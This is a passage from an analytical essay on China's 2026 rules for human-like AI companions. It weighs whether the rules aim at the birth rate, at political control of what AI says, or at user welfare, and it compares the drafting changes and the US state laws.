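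Both cases assume 1.3 births per marriage, the number of births in 2025 divided by the number of marriages in 2024. This ratio is crude because many of the babies born in 2025 were second or third children of couples who had married years before.

The high case may be too high for several reasons. It counts every user who does not marry as one lost wedding, but two of these users might have married each other, and the person a user would have married might marry someone else. The latter is especially likely when the user is a man, because China has many more men than women, so another man may marry the woman he would have met. A woman who stops looking is more likely to mean one fewer wedding. The calculation also counts postponed marriages as lost and ignores people whom AI helps to find a partner. If there were enough of them, AI would increase the number of marriages.

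The effect could still be larger than the high case in the table, and an official thinking about 2035 could reasonably worry about that. The number of generative AI users in China grew by 141.7 percent in 2025, and a more convincing companion could keep more people from dating. Companion apps themselves have grown less steadily, however, and downloads of Xingye and Maoxiang have collapsed.

China had about 1.6 million fewer births in 2025 than in 2024. By the same calculation, AI romance could explain the whole drop only if it had prevented more than 80 percent of the marriages that single users in the high case would otherwise have entered. It would also have had to prevent most of them in 2024 or earlier, when far fewer people used AI.

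The widely quoted totals for companion apps would give much larger results, but they do not measure active users in China. Business Standard's *Women are falling in love with AI chatbots. It's a problem* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports more than 147 million users for Xingye and Talkie in September 2025. Talkie is the version that MiniMax sells outside China, and a total this large probably includes everyone who ever signed up. Using it in the low case would multiply the result by about 45. ThePrint gives a monthly figure of 23.5 million, but only for Talkie, which it wrongly presents as the most popular app in China's own companion industry.

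Totals for AI use in general need similar care. Beijing Review's July article puts the monthly users of mobile AI apps at 722 million, 120 million more than the official number of people in China who use generative AI at all, so the two figures must count different things.

### The older causes of low fertility

Most of the fall in births came before ChatGPT. Simpler companions such as Microsoft's Xiaoice already existed then, but they could not hold the long, convincing conversations users describe now. When the new companion apps boomed in 2025, marriage registrations rose by about 11 percent. Easier registration probably helped, so AI could still have discouraged some marriages, but too few to prevent the rise.

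The age structure of the population affects births far more than AI romance would, even in the high case. China had about 24 million births in 1990 and about 18 million in 2000, so roughly a quarter fewer women turned 25 in 2025 than in 2015. Even if these women married and had children at the same rates as the older group, they would have about a quarter fewer babies.

They are also having children at a lower rate, and money is one of the main reasons. The YuWa Population Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, estimated in 2024 that raising a child to age 18 costs about 538,000 yuan on average, more than six times the country's GDP per person. The new national childcare payment totals 10,800 yuan over three years, or 2 percent of that cost. Marriage itself is also expensive, because many families expect the groom to provide a flat before the wedding.

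Work affects both marriage and births. Long hours leave little time to meet anyone, and some employers avoid hiring or promoting women who may soon take maternity leave. *Perceived economic uncertainties and childbearing intentions among young cohorts in China* surveyed people aged 17 to 33 and found that those more optimistic about the economy and job market were more likely to plan to have children. This too is a correlation, although the study controlled for people's own economic circumstances.

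Women also have reason to expect to do more of the housework if they marry. In the statistics bureau's 2018 time-use survey, women averaged 126 minutes of housework a day and men 45. An unmarried woman can already see this difference in her parents' home, but an AI boyfriend that always listens may make it harder to ignore.

Some of these pressures may also lead people to AI, as they seem to have done for Mercury Lu and Li Huan, who both lacked the energy for other people. If exhausting jobs keep people single and make chatbots attractive, people with AI partners will marry less often than others even if the AI has no effect on whether they marry.

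## The rules as control over what human-like AI says

The Measures restrict political content but never mention births. Article 8(1) bans content that incites subversion or goes against core socialist values, the Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Article 11 applies the same values to the data companies use to train AI companions. In April the CAC official who introduced the rules named national security among their aims, CGTN reported. The government therefore admits that it wants to limit what companions say about politics. The social-control explanation is the stronger claim that this wish is a reason the rules exist.

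People who suspect the rules are meant for control have different aims in mind. Some think officials want to keep forbidden political content out of companions' replies. Others think the Party is uneasy about any trusted, persuasive voice it does not control. Still others think the state wants to know more about users' emotional lives. These suspicions rest on different articles of the Measures, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

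### Who reads the rules as control

AI News' *China's AI companion rules* (2026) makes the most careful case for this explanation. It divides the rules into a "safety half", which addresses documented harms, and a "control half", which "hands Beijing a lever over what these systems may say". AI News argues that the control half serves the state rather than users, although it is worded as user protection. It considers both purposes real and does not claim that officials wrote one half as cover for the other.

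Improve the News Foundation (2025), an aggregator that prints opposing readings of the same story, did carry that stronger claim. Its critical reading was that Beijing had no genuine concern for users and feared that chatbots threatened Party control. The evidence was that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of content and demanded ideological tests for chatbots. Both are examples of how China treats AI in general, and both predate any rules on companions.

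Other versions of the claim appear only in headlines. In *China Issues Draft Rules for AI Simulating Human Personality*, Gao and Woo (2025) reported for Reuters that Beijing wanted stronger safety and ethical requirements. A website that republished their report added a line above it calling the draft "another way to tighten political control". Their report mentioned national security only in a sentence on banned content. IBTimes UK's *China Cracks Down on AI* raised the question of censorship below its headline, but its text described the draft as going beyond content safety to "emotional and psychological oversight".

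Research on censorship and surveillance gives these suspicions some background. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, covers AI in Chinese policing and courts, censorship by technology companies, and the monitoring of public opinion in minority languages. The Future of Free Speech (2025), an American group, examined how generative AI affects expression in China. Both reports predate the December draft. They make a political motive believable for almost any Chinese AI rule, so they cannot show that this particular rule had one.

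Analysts who worked through the text mostly saw a different target. Singer and Sheehan saw the draft as a step beyond content control, and according to Just Security, the rules target emotional dependence, "apart from anything a chatbot might say". Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun that regulators were concerned with algorithms that manipulate users by simulating feelings, rather than with emotional expression as such. They gave the political clause half a sentence, as part of a general ban on illegal content. A Chinese law firm has good reason not to speculate about political motives in a client newsletter, but the two American publications had no such reason.

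### The political list grew

*China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* called the final rules "far more watered-down" than the draft and took this as a sign that regulators had listened to industry. Several duties were weakened, but the list of political restrictions became longer.

The December draft banned content that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour and interests, undermines ethnic unity or involves illegal religious activities. It also banned rumours that disrupt the economy and society. The final list, in City-Yuwa's translation, is about twice as long. The table compares both lists with the 2023 rules on generative AI, which already applied to all kinds of chatbots.

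| | 2023 rules | December draft | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned in what the AI generates** | | | |
| Endangering national security and interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inciting separatism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promoting ethnic hatred or discrimination | Yes | No ("undermining ethnic unity") | Yes |
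| Going against core socialist values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undermining social stability | Yes | No | No |
| Illegal religious activities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Historical nihilism | No | No | Yes |
| Inciting group antagonism | No | No | Yes |
| **Required of training data** | | | |
| Conforming to core socialist values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reflecting traditional Chinese culture | No | Yes | No |

Most of the additions were already law. The 2023 rules cover any service that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, including companions, and the Measures do not suspend those rules. A companion that called for the overthrow of the socialist system would have broken Chinese rules in 2024, and would still have broken them if the Measures had kept the draft's short list. The simplest explanation for the additions is that the drafters replaced an unusually short list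 with the customary one.

Nobody outside the government knows who lengthened the list. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, may have asked for the change, since it helped to issue the final text and the CAC had published the draft alone. The ministry also approved the 2022 rules on deepfakes and the 2023 rules, so its signature is not a sign of special alarm about companions.

Only historical nihilism and group antagonism appear in neither of the earlier texts. Historical nihilism is the Party's term for denying its account of history, for instance by questioning the official stories of revolutionary heroes. It was a target well before AI companions, and in 2021 the CAC opened a hotline for reporting it. Companion apps give regulators a particular reason to worry about it, because users can ask a character to play a historical figure. It is unknown whether the drafters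 had this in mind.

The political clause in Article 8 of the Measures applies only to providing a service, while the lists in the draft and the 2023 rules also apply to using one. A user who gets a companion to say something prohibited therefore does not violate the Measures, though that user must still follow the 2023 rules.

### "Group antagonism" and disputes between the sexes

The Measures do not define "group antagonism", which could cover quarrels between regions, classes, generations or fans of rival celebrities. The campaigns on marriage content show that it can also cover disputes between men and women. CCTV applied a very similar phrase to praise of single life, and the CAC named "gender antagonism" two months before the Measures added the broader term.

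A regulator could plausibly use Article 8(1) against a companion that tells an unhappy user that men are not worth marrying. Article 8(1) is broader than the campaigns because it covers whatever a service generates, even if only one person reads it. A cautious company might train its characters to avoid such remarks before a regulator objects.

The social-control and birth-rate explanations overlap only slightly here. An AI boyfriend who never criticises other men still competes with them, probably more effectively than one who complains. As a way to protect marriage, the phrase would restrict only a few sentences and leave the relationship alone. It more likely came from the general vocabulary of internet regulation, where it had become common by 2026.

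### Values in the training data

Article 11 requires training data to come from lawful sources and to comply with laws, administrative regulations and core socialist values. The equivalent article of the general 2023 rules covers lawful sources, intellectual property, personal information and data quality, but not values. On paper, the Measures impose ideological requirements at an earlier stage of production than the 2023 rules do.

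Chinese companies were already doing much of this. Singer and Sheehan explain that the 2023 rules required companies to uphold core socialist values without specifying how to check compliance. Several months later, TC260 issued a document with tests for training data and for a model's answers. It lists more than 30 safety risks, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, are also concerns in other countries. Others are specific to China, and the document includes guidance on questions about the country's political system and history.

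The tests set numerical limits. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check it and reject it if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. The finished model must refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer. TC260 also limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions, including ones about Chinese history and culture, so companies cannot comply by making the model avoid these subjects altogether.

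A later draft of the national standard, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has the same emphasis. CSET describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. These requirements apply to general chatbots, and TC260 did not write them specifically for companions.

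The December draft went further, requiring datasets to conform to core socialist values and reflect what it called China's excellent traditional culture. *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), written by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim for its clients, highlighted this requirement. The draft also urged companies to build an "application ecosystem" consistent with those values. The final Measures contain neither the cultural requirement nor the ecosystem phrase.

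The cultural requirement would have been hard to meet, because large models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it foreign or about subjects such as computer code. That may be the only reason the final text omits it. Still, the edits changed what companies must do. The draft required them to build services that reflected the right values and culture, whereas under the final text a companion can comply by avoiding politics and talking about everyday subjects.

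The Measures only encourage companies, in general terms, to extend AI companions into "cultural communication". China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms go further by telling companies to uphold "mainstream" values and actively spread "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content. If the government had wanted AI companions to win users over to its ideology, it could have copied this requirement.

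### Does standard wording explain anything?

The usual reply to the social-control explanation is that most Chinese internet rules contain political clauses. Article 6 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law promotes core socialist values. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis, which cover deepfakes and similar media, invoke them in the first sentence of Article 1, as did the draft in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* treated the political items in the companion draft as familiar illegal content and the emotional harms it covers as new.

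If officials would have included a clause anyway, its presence reveals little about why they wrote this particular set of rules. The reply therefore shows that the demand for political control cannot explain why companions got rules of their own in 2026. The government presumably still cares a great deal about political control, since it puts the same demand in every rule.

The argument is weaker for the parts that are not standard. The references to historical nihilism and group antagonism were new compared with the 2023 rules, and so was the clause on values in training data. But these are small additions to an already extensive system of political control, and TC260 was already testing for the training-data requirement. They are unlikely to be the reason five government bodies produced 32 articles.

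The scope of the Measures is stronger evidence than their vocabulary, because a rule aimed mainly at political content would be unlikely to exempt the products most likely to receive political questions. Article 2 generally exempts question-answering, education and research tools, which are the services that people ask about the Cultural Revolution or Taiwan. Work agents are also exempt, and Beijing has been encouraging them. The Next Web reported that regulators issued guidance on the managed development of agents in May 2026, followed in June by national standards on how agents identify themselves and use tools.

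One counterargument is that a model which gives an approved answer as an assistant may give a different one when playing a rebel general or a jealous lover. Long conversations can also weaken the effect of its training. Since users can create any number of characters, a company cannot test them all. Regulators who knew this could reasonably have wanted separate political rules for companions.

If the rules were meant to control what human-like AI says about politics, their safety assessment and penalties do not reflect that purpose. The assessment, which companies must complete, has no heading for political answers given in character. Just Security points out that it has none for emotional dependence either, so its headings do not favour the official explanation. The Measures' highest fines apply when a breach has harmed someone's life or health. Serious political breaches would mostly fall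 under other laws with heavier penalties.

Politics also gets little attention in the official publicity. Xinhua's July account focuses on dependence, distress and personal data. China's official interpretation of the rules, as described by AI News, cites the lawsuits against Character.AI, an American inquiry into companion services and European action against Replika. Italy's data protection authority had fined the company behind Replika five million euros. None of these cases was about a chatbot's politics. Officials may have preferred to talk about children, but they have usually been open about ideology in other internet campaigns.

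### A voice that people trust

The idea that Beijing worries about persuasion fits the scope of the Measures better. A chatbot that someone has confided in for two years may influence that person more than a search engine could, even if it never says anything illegal. On this view, the drafters singled out emotional relationships because a chatbot can more easily influence people who trust it.

Xin's comparison of the December draft with American state laws comes closest to a Chinese statement of this idea. In the abstract, she contrasts America's "procedural defence" with China's "value embedding", which puts values into the design of the AI. She presents value embedding as a way to protect vulnerable users, but a critic could use almost the same description to accuse China of controlling what AI says.

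But Xin was writing about the draft, and the final Measures dropped some of the language that best supports her reading. Other Chinese legal scholarship has a different emphasis. Dong and Wang, for example, name emotional dependence and safety incidents as the main risks of human-like AI.

Official documents warn that AI could shape people's beliefs. TC260's 2024 safety framework lists "cognitive warfare" among its risks and describes social media bots that gain influence over public debate and public values. This is an ideological risk from AI that passes for human, but the bots post in public rather than talking privately with a user as a companion does. The framework's 2025 entry on companions covers dependence and influence over users' behaviour, but not influence over their politics.

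On 2 April 2026, eight days before the Measures, ten government departments issued ethics-review rules that treat emotional and political influence separately. According to Duan and colleagues, the rules require outside expert review for research on human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. A separate category covers systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness". The lawyers think companion robots could fall into the first category, and give large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders as examples of the second. Regulators who saw AI lovers as a propaganda risk could have used the second category, but the lawyers did not place them in it.

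digitaldoppelganger, in *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend*, offers a broader social version of the argument. The writer thinks that Beijing treats emotional interaction as something to govern once an AI begins to compete with human bonds. The protection of real relationships in Articles 8 and 10 supports this. The writer also includes companions that undermine "the family unit" among those Beijing rejects, but the Measures do not mention the family in that way. They mention parents as guardians of children.

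The best evidence for a security concern specific to companions is Article 8(3), which most commentators pass over. It bans content that draws out state secrets, work secrets, trade secrets or private information, or obtains them by deception. The draft had a shorter version, and the 2023 rules have no direct equivalent. The ban makes particular sense for human-like AI, because an official who would never type a secret into a search engine might reveal one while complaining about work to a sympathetic AI companion. Here the state does appear to fear the intimacy itself, but because users might disclose too much rather than because the companion might change their politics.

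### What reaches the state

The draft contains no plan to monitor companion services secretly, though some coverage has presented the rules as a surveillance system. The German technology site heise online reported that China would "secretly monitor" the services, which may be a translation mistake. The draft's third article promised supervision that was tolerant, prudent and, in a literal translation, "classified and graded". This means that regulators sort services by type and risk, but "classified" can also mean secret. digitaldoppelganger's headline exaggerates deliberately, and the writer concedes in the first sentence that Beijing is not really watching anyone's girlfriend.

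The information companies must send to the state is about the service as a whole. They submit the safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews it every year and shares information from it with other departments. The assessment covers training data, safety measures, the handling of crises and complaints, the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. The December draft would also have required companies to report how users were distributed across groups, but the final version omits this. Companies must separately file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation systems. The Measures do not require them to submit conversations for either the assessment or the filing.

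The company keeps the sensitive material, which includes the chats, the user's age, the emergency contact and any signs of distress that its systems detect. It must also store network logs, as Chinese law already required of online services. In a crisis, Article 13 requires the company to call the guardian or emergency contact, not the police.

The state can still obtain this material. Article 16 limits the sharing of chats except where the law provides otherwise, and the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to help the police and state-security agencies with investigations. Officials can also inspect a company's premises, and Article 29 requires the company to support and cooperate with inspections. The 2023 rules expressly require inspectors to keep personal information confidential. The Measures do not repeat this requirement, though inspectors have similar duties under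 other data laws.

Police could therefore have obtained someone's conversations with a Doubao character before July 2026, just as they could obtain messages from other Chinese apps. The Measures increase what police might find. A company that must look for distress in its users will probably keep some record of finding it, and one that checks identities can more easily link a private conversation to a named person. This reduces users' privacy, whether or not any official wanted it to.

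The changes to the draft suggest that collecting such information was not the purpose. The December draft required companies to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence. Under the final text, companies have a looser duty to identify safety risks facing users and to respond when they notice extreme emotion, though this still involves monitoring.

A second, more revealing edit was to Article 23 of the draft, which required companies to restrict or suspend service to any user they found to present a "major security risk", keep records and report to the authorities. The phrase was vague enough to include a suicidal teenager or a political dissident. The final version, Article 24, concerns risks in the service instead of the user, and drops the duty to report. Officials who wanted to use companions to inform on users would have kept the draft's wording.

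Article 14 of the 2023 rules still requires companies to report users who carry out illegal activities with generative AI. This duty is narrower than the deleted clause because it depends on illegal conduct, not on a judgement that someone is risky. Complaining about the government to an AI companion would not clearly count as illegal activity, but a nervous company might report it anyway to be safe.

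One proposal for applying the Measures could even lead companies to learn less about users' feelings. Singer and Sheehan reported in February that TC260 had begun work on a technical standard to accompany the rules. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, suggested three signs of emotional interaction: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. A conversation with two of these signs would fall under the rules. Under this test, a company could avoid the rules by switching off emotion recognition, because only the third sign could then be present.

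### Enforcement on political grounds

The enforcement reported around the Measures has mostly concerned matters other than politics. According to AI News, Shanghai's regulator removed 14,000 agents before the Measures took effect, on grounds that included impersonating official bodies, vulgar role-play and collecting personal data without permission. Impersonating an official body comes closest to politics, but it is also a common method of fraud. In the best-known criminal case against a Chinese companion app, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat to prison in September 2025 over obscene conversations between the app's characters and users.

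This record is weak evidence against a political motive, because China does not publicise all its censorship and companies usually remove risky answers before a regulator sees them. The clearest political case involving human-like chatbots dates from the summer of 2017, nearly nine years before the government issued the Measures. Reuters reported that Tencent withdrew two chatbots, BabyQ and Microsoft's XiaoBing, from its messaging service QQ after users circulated their answers to political questions. When asked whether it loved the Communist Party, BabyQ had replied that it did not.

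## What the drafting changes, the gaps and foreign laws suggest about motive

If officials had mainly wanted more marriages and births, the Measures would probably restrict single adults in their twenties and thirties most, and restrict virtual boyfriends more than virtual friends. If they had mainly wanted to prevent dependence and self-harm, the strictest rules would cover the most vulnerable users, whatever role the AI plays, and many provisions would deal with how companies run the product.

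The final text looks much more like the second description. Virtual partners appear only in Article 14, which protects people under 18, and nobody in China can legally marry before 20. The same sentence of the article also bans virtual relatives, which don't keep anyone from marrying. For adults, the Measures treat a chatbot that plays a lover the same as one that plays a friend.

If the motive was social control, one would expect the rules to limit political content tightly and give the state information about users. The drafters lengthened the list of banned political content but dropped the duty to report risky users, so the revision is mixed evidence for this explanation.

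### What changed between December and April

| | December draft | Measures | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally | Only continuous emotional interaction, with named exemptions | Lighter |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14 | Mixed |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings | Lighter |
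| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes and calls a contact | Lighter |
| Dependent users | Provider assesses dependence and intervenes in addiction | Pop-up reminder that the content comes from an AI | Lighter |
| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time | Lighter |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Lighter |
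| Emergency contacts | Collected from minors and older users | Collected from all users | Heavier |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan | Heavier |

The December draft did not mention virtual partners. Under the revision, a 16-year-old can no longer have a virtual girlfriend, even with parental consent, but no longer needs that consent to have an AI friend. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) calls the new ban arguably the sharpest red line in the document.

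Concern about sexual content and immature users explains the ban without the birth rate. Regulators already had this concern in June 2025, when Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the companion app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, as Sixth Tone reported. A supporter of the birth-rate explanation could argue that habits formed at 16 may last until 26 and affect marriage, but the concern about content was more immediate.

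The birth-rate explanation cannot account for either version of the rule on older users, who are past having children. The draft's ban on imitating their relatives may have been a precaution against fraud, since an AI that sounds like a grandson could persuade a lonely person to hand over their savings. Dropping the ban made room for the companionship for older people that the government promotes. Its removal fits slightly awkwardly with the official rationale, though, because a widow who talks every evening to a copy of her dead husband seems likely to become dependent on it.

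Singer and Sheehan called the human takeover logistically complicated and cited an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale. He had pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. A regulator who cared about suicide could therefore still have removed this requirement. The draft also required companies to call an emergency contact when an older user faced a major financial loss, and the final text extends this to all users.

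The weaker rules on dependence are harder to reconcile with the official reasons. The draft required a company to intervene when a user was addicted, but the Measures require only a pop-up. The government therefore relaxed its rules on the problem that its publicity would emphasise in July. But it strengthened the right to leave a conversation. The draft applied this right only to "emotional companionship services", while the Measures apply it to every service they cover and specifically ban companies from prolonging the interaction to stop a user from leaving.

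Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would soften or remove the rule on training data. Nearly all the companies trained their models on users' conversations, and existing standards let them do so unless a user opted out. Requiring them to ask every user first would have cut off much of this training data and made Chinese AI less competitive. The CAC did narrow the rule, and the correct prediction supports the view in *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* that regulators had listened to industry. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story, reported that some companies had warned that rigid rules would impede innovation. Duan and colleagues expect that the opt-out system may still have to change, so the companies did not get everything they might have wanted.

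"Watered-down" fairly describes most of the table, but not the fines, the ban for minors or the collection of emergency contacts from every user. Most of the edits made the rules cheaper or easier to follow, and none made it harder for an adult to find an AI partner. If anyone involved in the revision was thinking about births, the text shows little sign of it. The one possible exception is in Article 6, where the drafters added child care to the uses of human-like AI that the government encourages. Cheaper help with children might appeal to an official worried about births, but nothing in the article connects the two.

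### The clause on human relationships

The best textual support for the birth-rate explanation is the protection of human relationships, which the drafters kept but reworded. The December draft prohibited services that damage "social interpersonal relationships", in the same item as false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. Article 8(5) of the Measures refers instead to "users' real interpersonal relationships" and lists this harm with excessive pandering and inducing dependence or addiction.

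The draft's phrase was broad enough to cover harm to society as a whole. A regulator who believed chatbots were keeping millions of people single could have called this damage to social relationships, without showing that any particular user was dependent. The final wording is about an individual user and their relationships.

The edit weakened the textual case for the birth-rate explanation. Suppose a married woman quarrels with her husband over her AI lover, and a single man stops dating because his AI girlfriend is easier company. The app may be harming the woman's real relationship, but the man may have no such relationship, unless a regulator counts his friends and parents, or a girlfriend he might otherwise have met. His situation matters more for the number of marriages, but it fits the final clause less well than it fitted the draft. The edit may have had nothing to do with marriage,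 because a lawyer tidying up a vague clause might well have made the same change.

Article 10 applies more closely to the single man because it forbids providers to make replacing social interaction a goal of the service. The draft already contained this ban, but it referred to "design" goals instead of "service" goals. A company can still comply if some of its users stop dating, as long as replacing social interaction isn't its goal. Social interaction also includes seeing friends and talking to colleagues.

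Chinese lawyers explain the concern with relationships in psychological terms. Duan and colleagues write that an AI's endless patience may change what users expect of other people and weaken their social skills. According to Sixth Tone, Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine China News Weekly that users may become less able to resolve emotional conflicts and build deep relationships. In the reported remarks, she did not extend this argument to births, but an official easily could, because someone who cannot settle a quarrel will probably find marriage difficult.

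### What stayed legal

Adults in China are still allowed to have AI romantic partners, and ByteDance helped Doubao users find new ones on its companion app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone reported that users had three months to move their data there. If officials had mainly wanted to end AI romance, they would have had an obvious reason to object to this.

Maoxiang's strictest limits depend on age. Its minor mode offers only four characters, all for schoolwork, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security. But Just Security also found that under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the platform only "may" require age verification, and turning on the mode is left largely to users or guardians. Minors can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. These are significant weaknesses in the protection of minors, where the Measures are strictest.

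Scripted romance games such as *Love and Deepspace* also remain available. The Measures cover AI that keeps up an emotional interaction, so they would not normally apply to characters that follow a written story. *China Announces Total Ban on 'Emotional Exchange' with AI*, from the Korean gaming site Inven Global, interprets them as covering "smart NPCs", game characters controlled by AI. That reading is plausible if such a character has a continuing relationship with the player, but the Measures do not impose the "total ban" in the headline.

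If officials feared that virtual boyfriends were lowering the birth rate, they had little reason to worry only about AI companions and not scripted characters in romance games. China's press and publication regulator already approves games individually, so it could restrict scripted romance without a new law. The drafters also banned a kind of virtual relationship for minors, so they could have written a similar ban for adults.

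A government may dislike something without banning it. A ban on adult AI romance would have angered users, been hard to enforce and hurt a growing industry. Estimates reported by Chinese state media put the AI companion market at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025. The gaps are therefore strong evidence that raising the birth rate was not the main motive, but only weak evidence that it played no part.

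### Why companies removed more than they had to

Some of the functions the companies removed had nothing to do with companionship. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, mentions language learning and scenario-based writing alongside role-play. The Measures exempt education and work tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the companies could have kept an English tutor that only corrected grammar.

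They did keep the AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping and booking. Maynard (2026), in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, explains that Chinese companies use the same word, *zhinengti*, for these agents and for chatbots with a fixed character. As a result, some English headlines made it seem that China was retreating from AI agents in general.

Unclear terms are probably one reason for the broad removals. A company cannot know whether a user who creates a history tutor will fall in love with it. Geopolitechs, analyzing the December draft, suggested that a tutor's status might depend on its purpose, its design and the depth of the user's relationship with it. A company could judge that depth only by examining private conversations. Dong and Wang add that the final Measures do not specify clearly enough whom they regulate, and propose different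 duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters for custom personas because the user writes the character but the company's model produces its replies.

The cost of compliance is another likely reason ByteDance moved personas from Doubao to Maoxiang. Just Security put Doubao's monthly users at about 345 million in March. If personas had stayed in Doubao, ByteDance might have needed to collect emergency contacts and identify minors across a huge number of accounts, most of which may never have had a companion. The move could confine these duties to a smaller app.

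The small fines would not have worried ByteDance much. Article 25 is more threatening because it requires app stores to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A breach involving one user's AI character could therefore have led to the removal of the whole Doubao app.

User-built characters had caused trouble before. In April 2023 the Chinese company MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created, according to Sixth Tone. A company aware of this might decide custom personas were not worth keeping in an assistant used by schoolchildren.

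Most of these reasons are inferences, although the companies reportedly cited uncertainty about the rules. Regulators may also have given private instructions. Chinese officials often steer companies informally, and Article 29 lets them summon the head of a company if they find a serious safety risk. The Shanghai regulator briefed nearly 100 platforms before the Measures took effect, but no order to close the personas has become public.

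The details of the closures give some reason to doubt a common order. Tencent acted two weeks before the deadline, and ByteDance and Alibaba differed in how much notice they gave users and how they treated old chats. An official who had privately demanded an end to AI romance is also unlikely to have let ByteDance recommend a replacement. An instruction to keep companions out of general assistants is more plausible, and would fit a concern about children or unclear responsibility better than a concern about births.

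### Which ministries signed

The National Health Commission, which handles childbirth policy, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers marriages, were not among the five bodies that issued the Measures. Their absence seems to be only weak evidence against the birth-rate explanation, because the commission is also responsible for mental health and the ministry for services for the elderly. The same reasoning would suggest that the government was not concerned about suicide or lonely pensioners.

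The National Development and Reform Commission, which did sign the Measures, helps draw up China's population strategy. But it also plans industrial policy and signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, so its signature does not show that it was thinking about births. The Ministry of Education signed the 2023 rules but not the Measures, even though the Measures are strictest about children.

A ministry can also influence a rule without signing it. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 4's list of departments that will supervise companions includes the press and publication authorities, which did not sign, and allows for others. Article 31 requires companion services that provide health care to also follow the health authorities' rules. The signatures are better evidence of who will enforce the Measures than of who wanted them, and they help little in choosing among the three explanations.

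### The American laws

New York and California passed laws on AI companions before China published its draft. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), on 1 January 2026. The table draws on Xin's comparison and the final text of the Measures.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is an AI | All users, at the start and every three hours | Anyone who might reasonably be misled, and all known minors | All users |
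| Break reminder | None | Known minors, every three hours | All users, every two hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect the risk and refer the user to crisis services | The same, with public safety procedures and yearly reports from July 2027 | Offer help, intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact |
| Virtual partners for minors | No ban | No ban, but limits on sexual content | Banned |
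| Inducing dependence | No rule | Rule for minors removed from the bill | Banned for all ages |
| Harm to human relationships | No rule | No rule | Banned, at least when it results from inducing dependence |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | Regulators; orders to stop the service and fines |

Daum noted that the Chinese rules appear to follow California's closely in places, according to *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen*. The overlap includes the AI notice, the break reminder and the response to suicidal users. Daum also pointed to China's exemptions for customer service and other uses. California also has exemptions, including one for video-game chatbots that talk only about the game.

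The resemblance may be deliberate. Singer and Sheehan write that China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts parts it finds useful. Li Qiangzhi, of a state telecommunications research institute, cited both American state laws in an official commentary published with the December draft. According to Geopolitechs' summary, he said the aims were to uphold human dignity, prevent addiction and protect life. He mentioned withdrawal from social life but not marriage or births.

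Concern had been growing in both countries at the same time. On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies that make companion chatbots. *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* (2025) observed that China published the second version of its AI safety framework, with its warning about dependence, four days later. That is too soon for the inquiry to have prompted the framework.

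SiliconANGLE's *China outlines rules to regulate human-like AI companion apps* (2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned when he signed SB 243 that the technology could exploit, mislead and endanger children. If such harms could lead California lawmakers to require break reminders and suicide-prevention procedures, the same provisions in China do not point to a policy on births.

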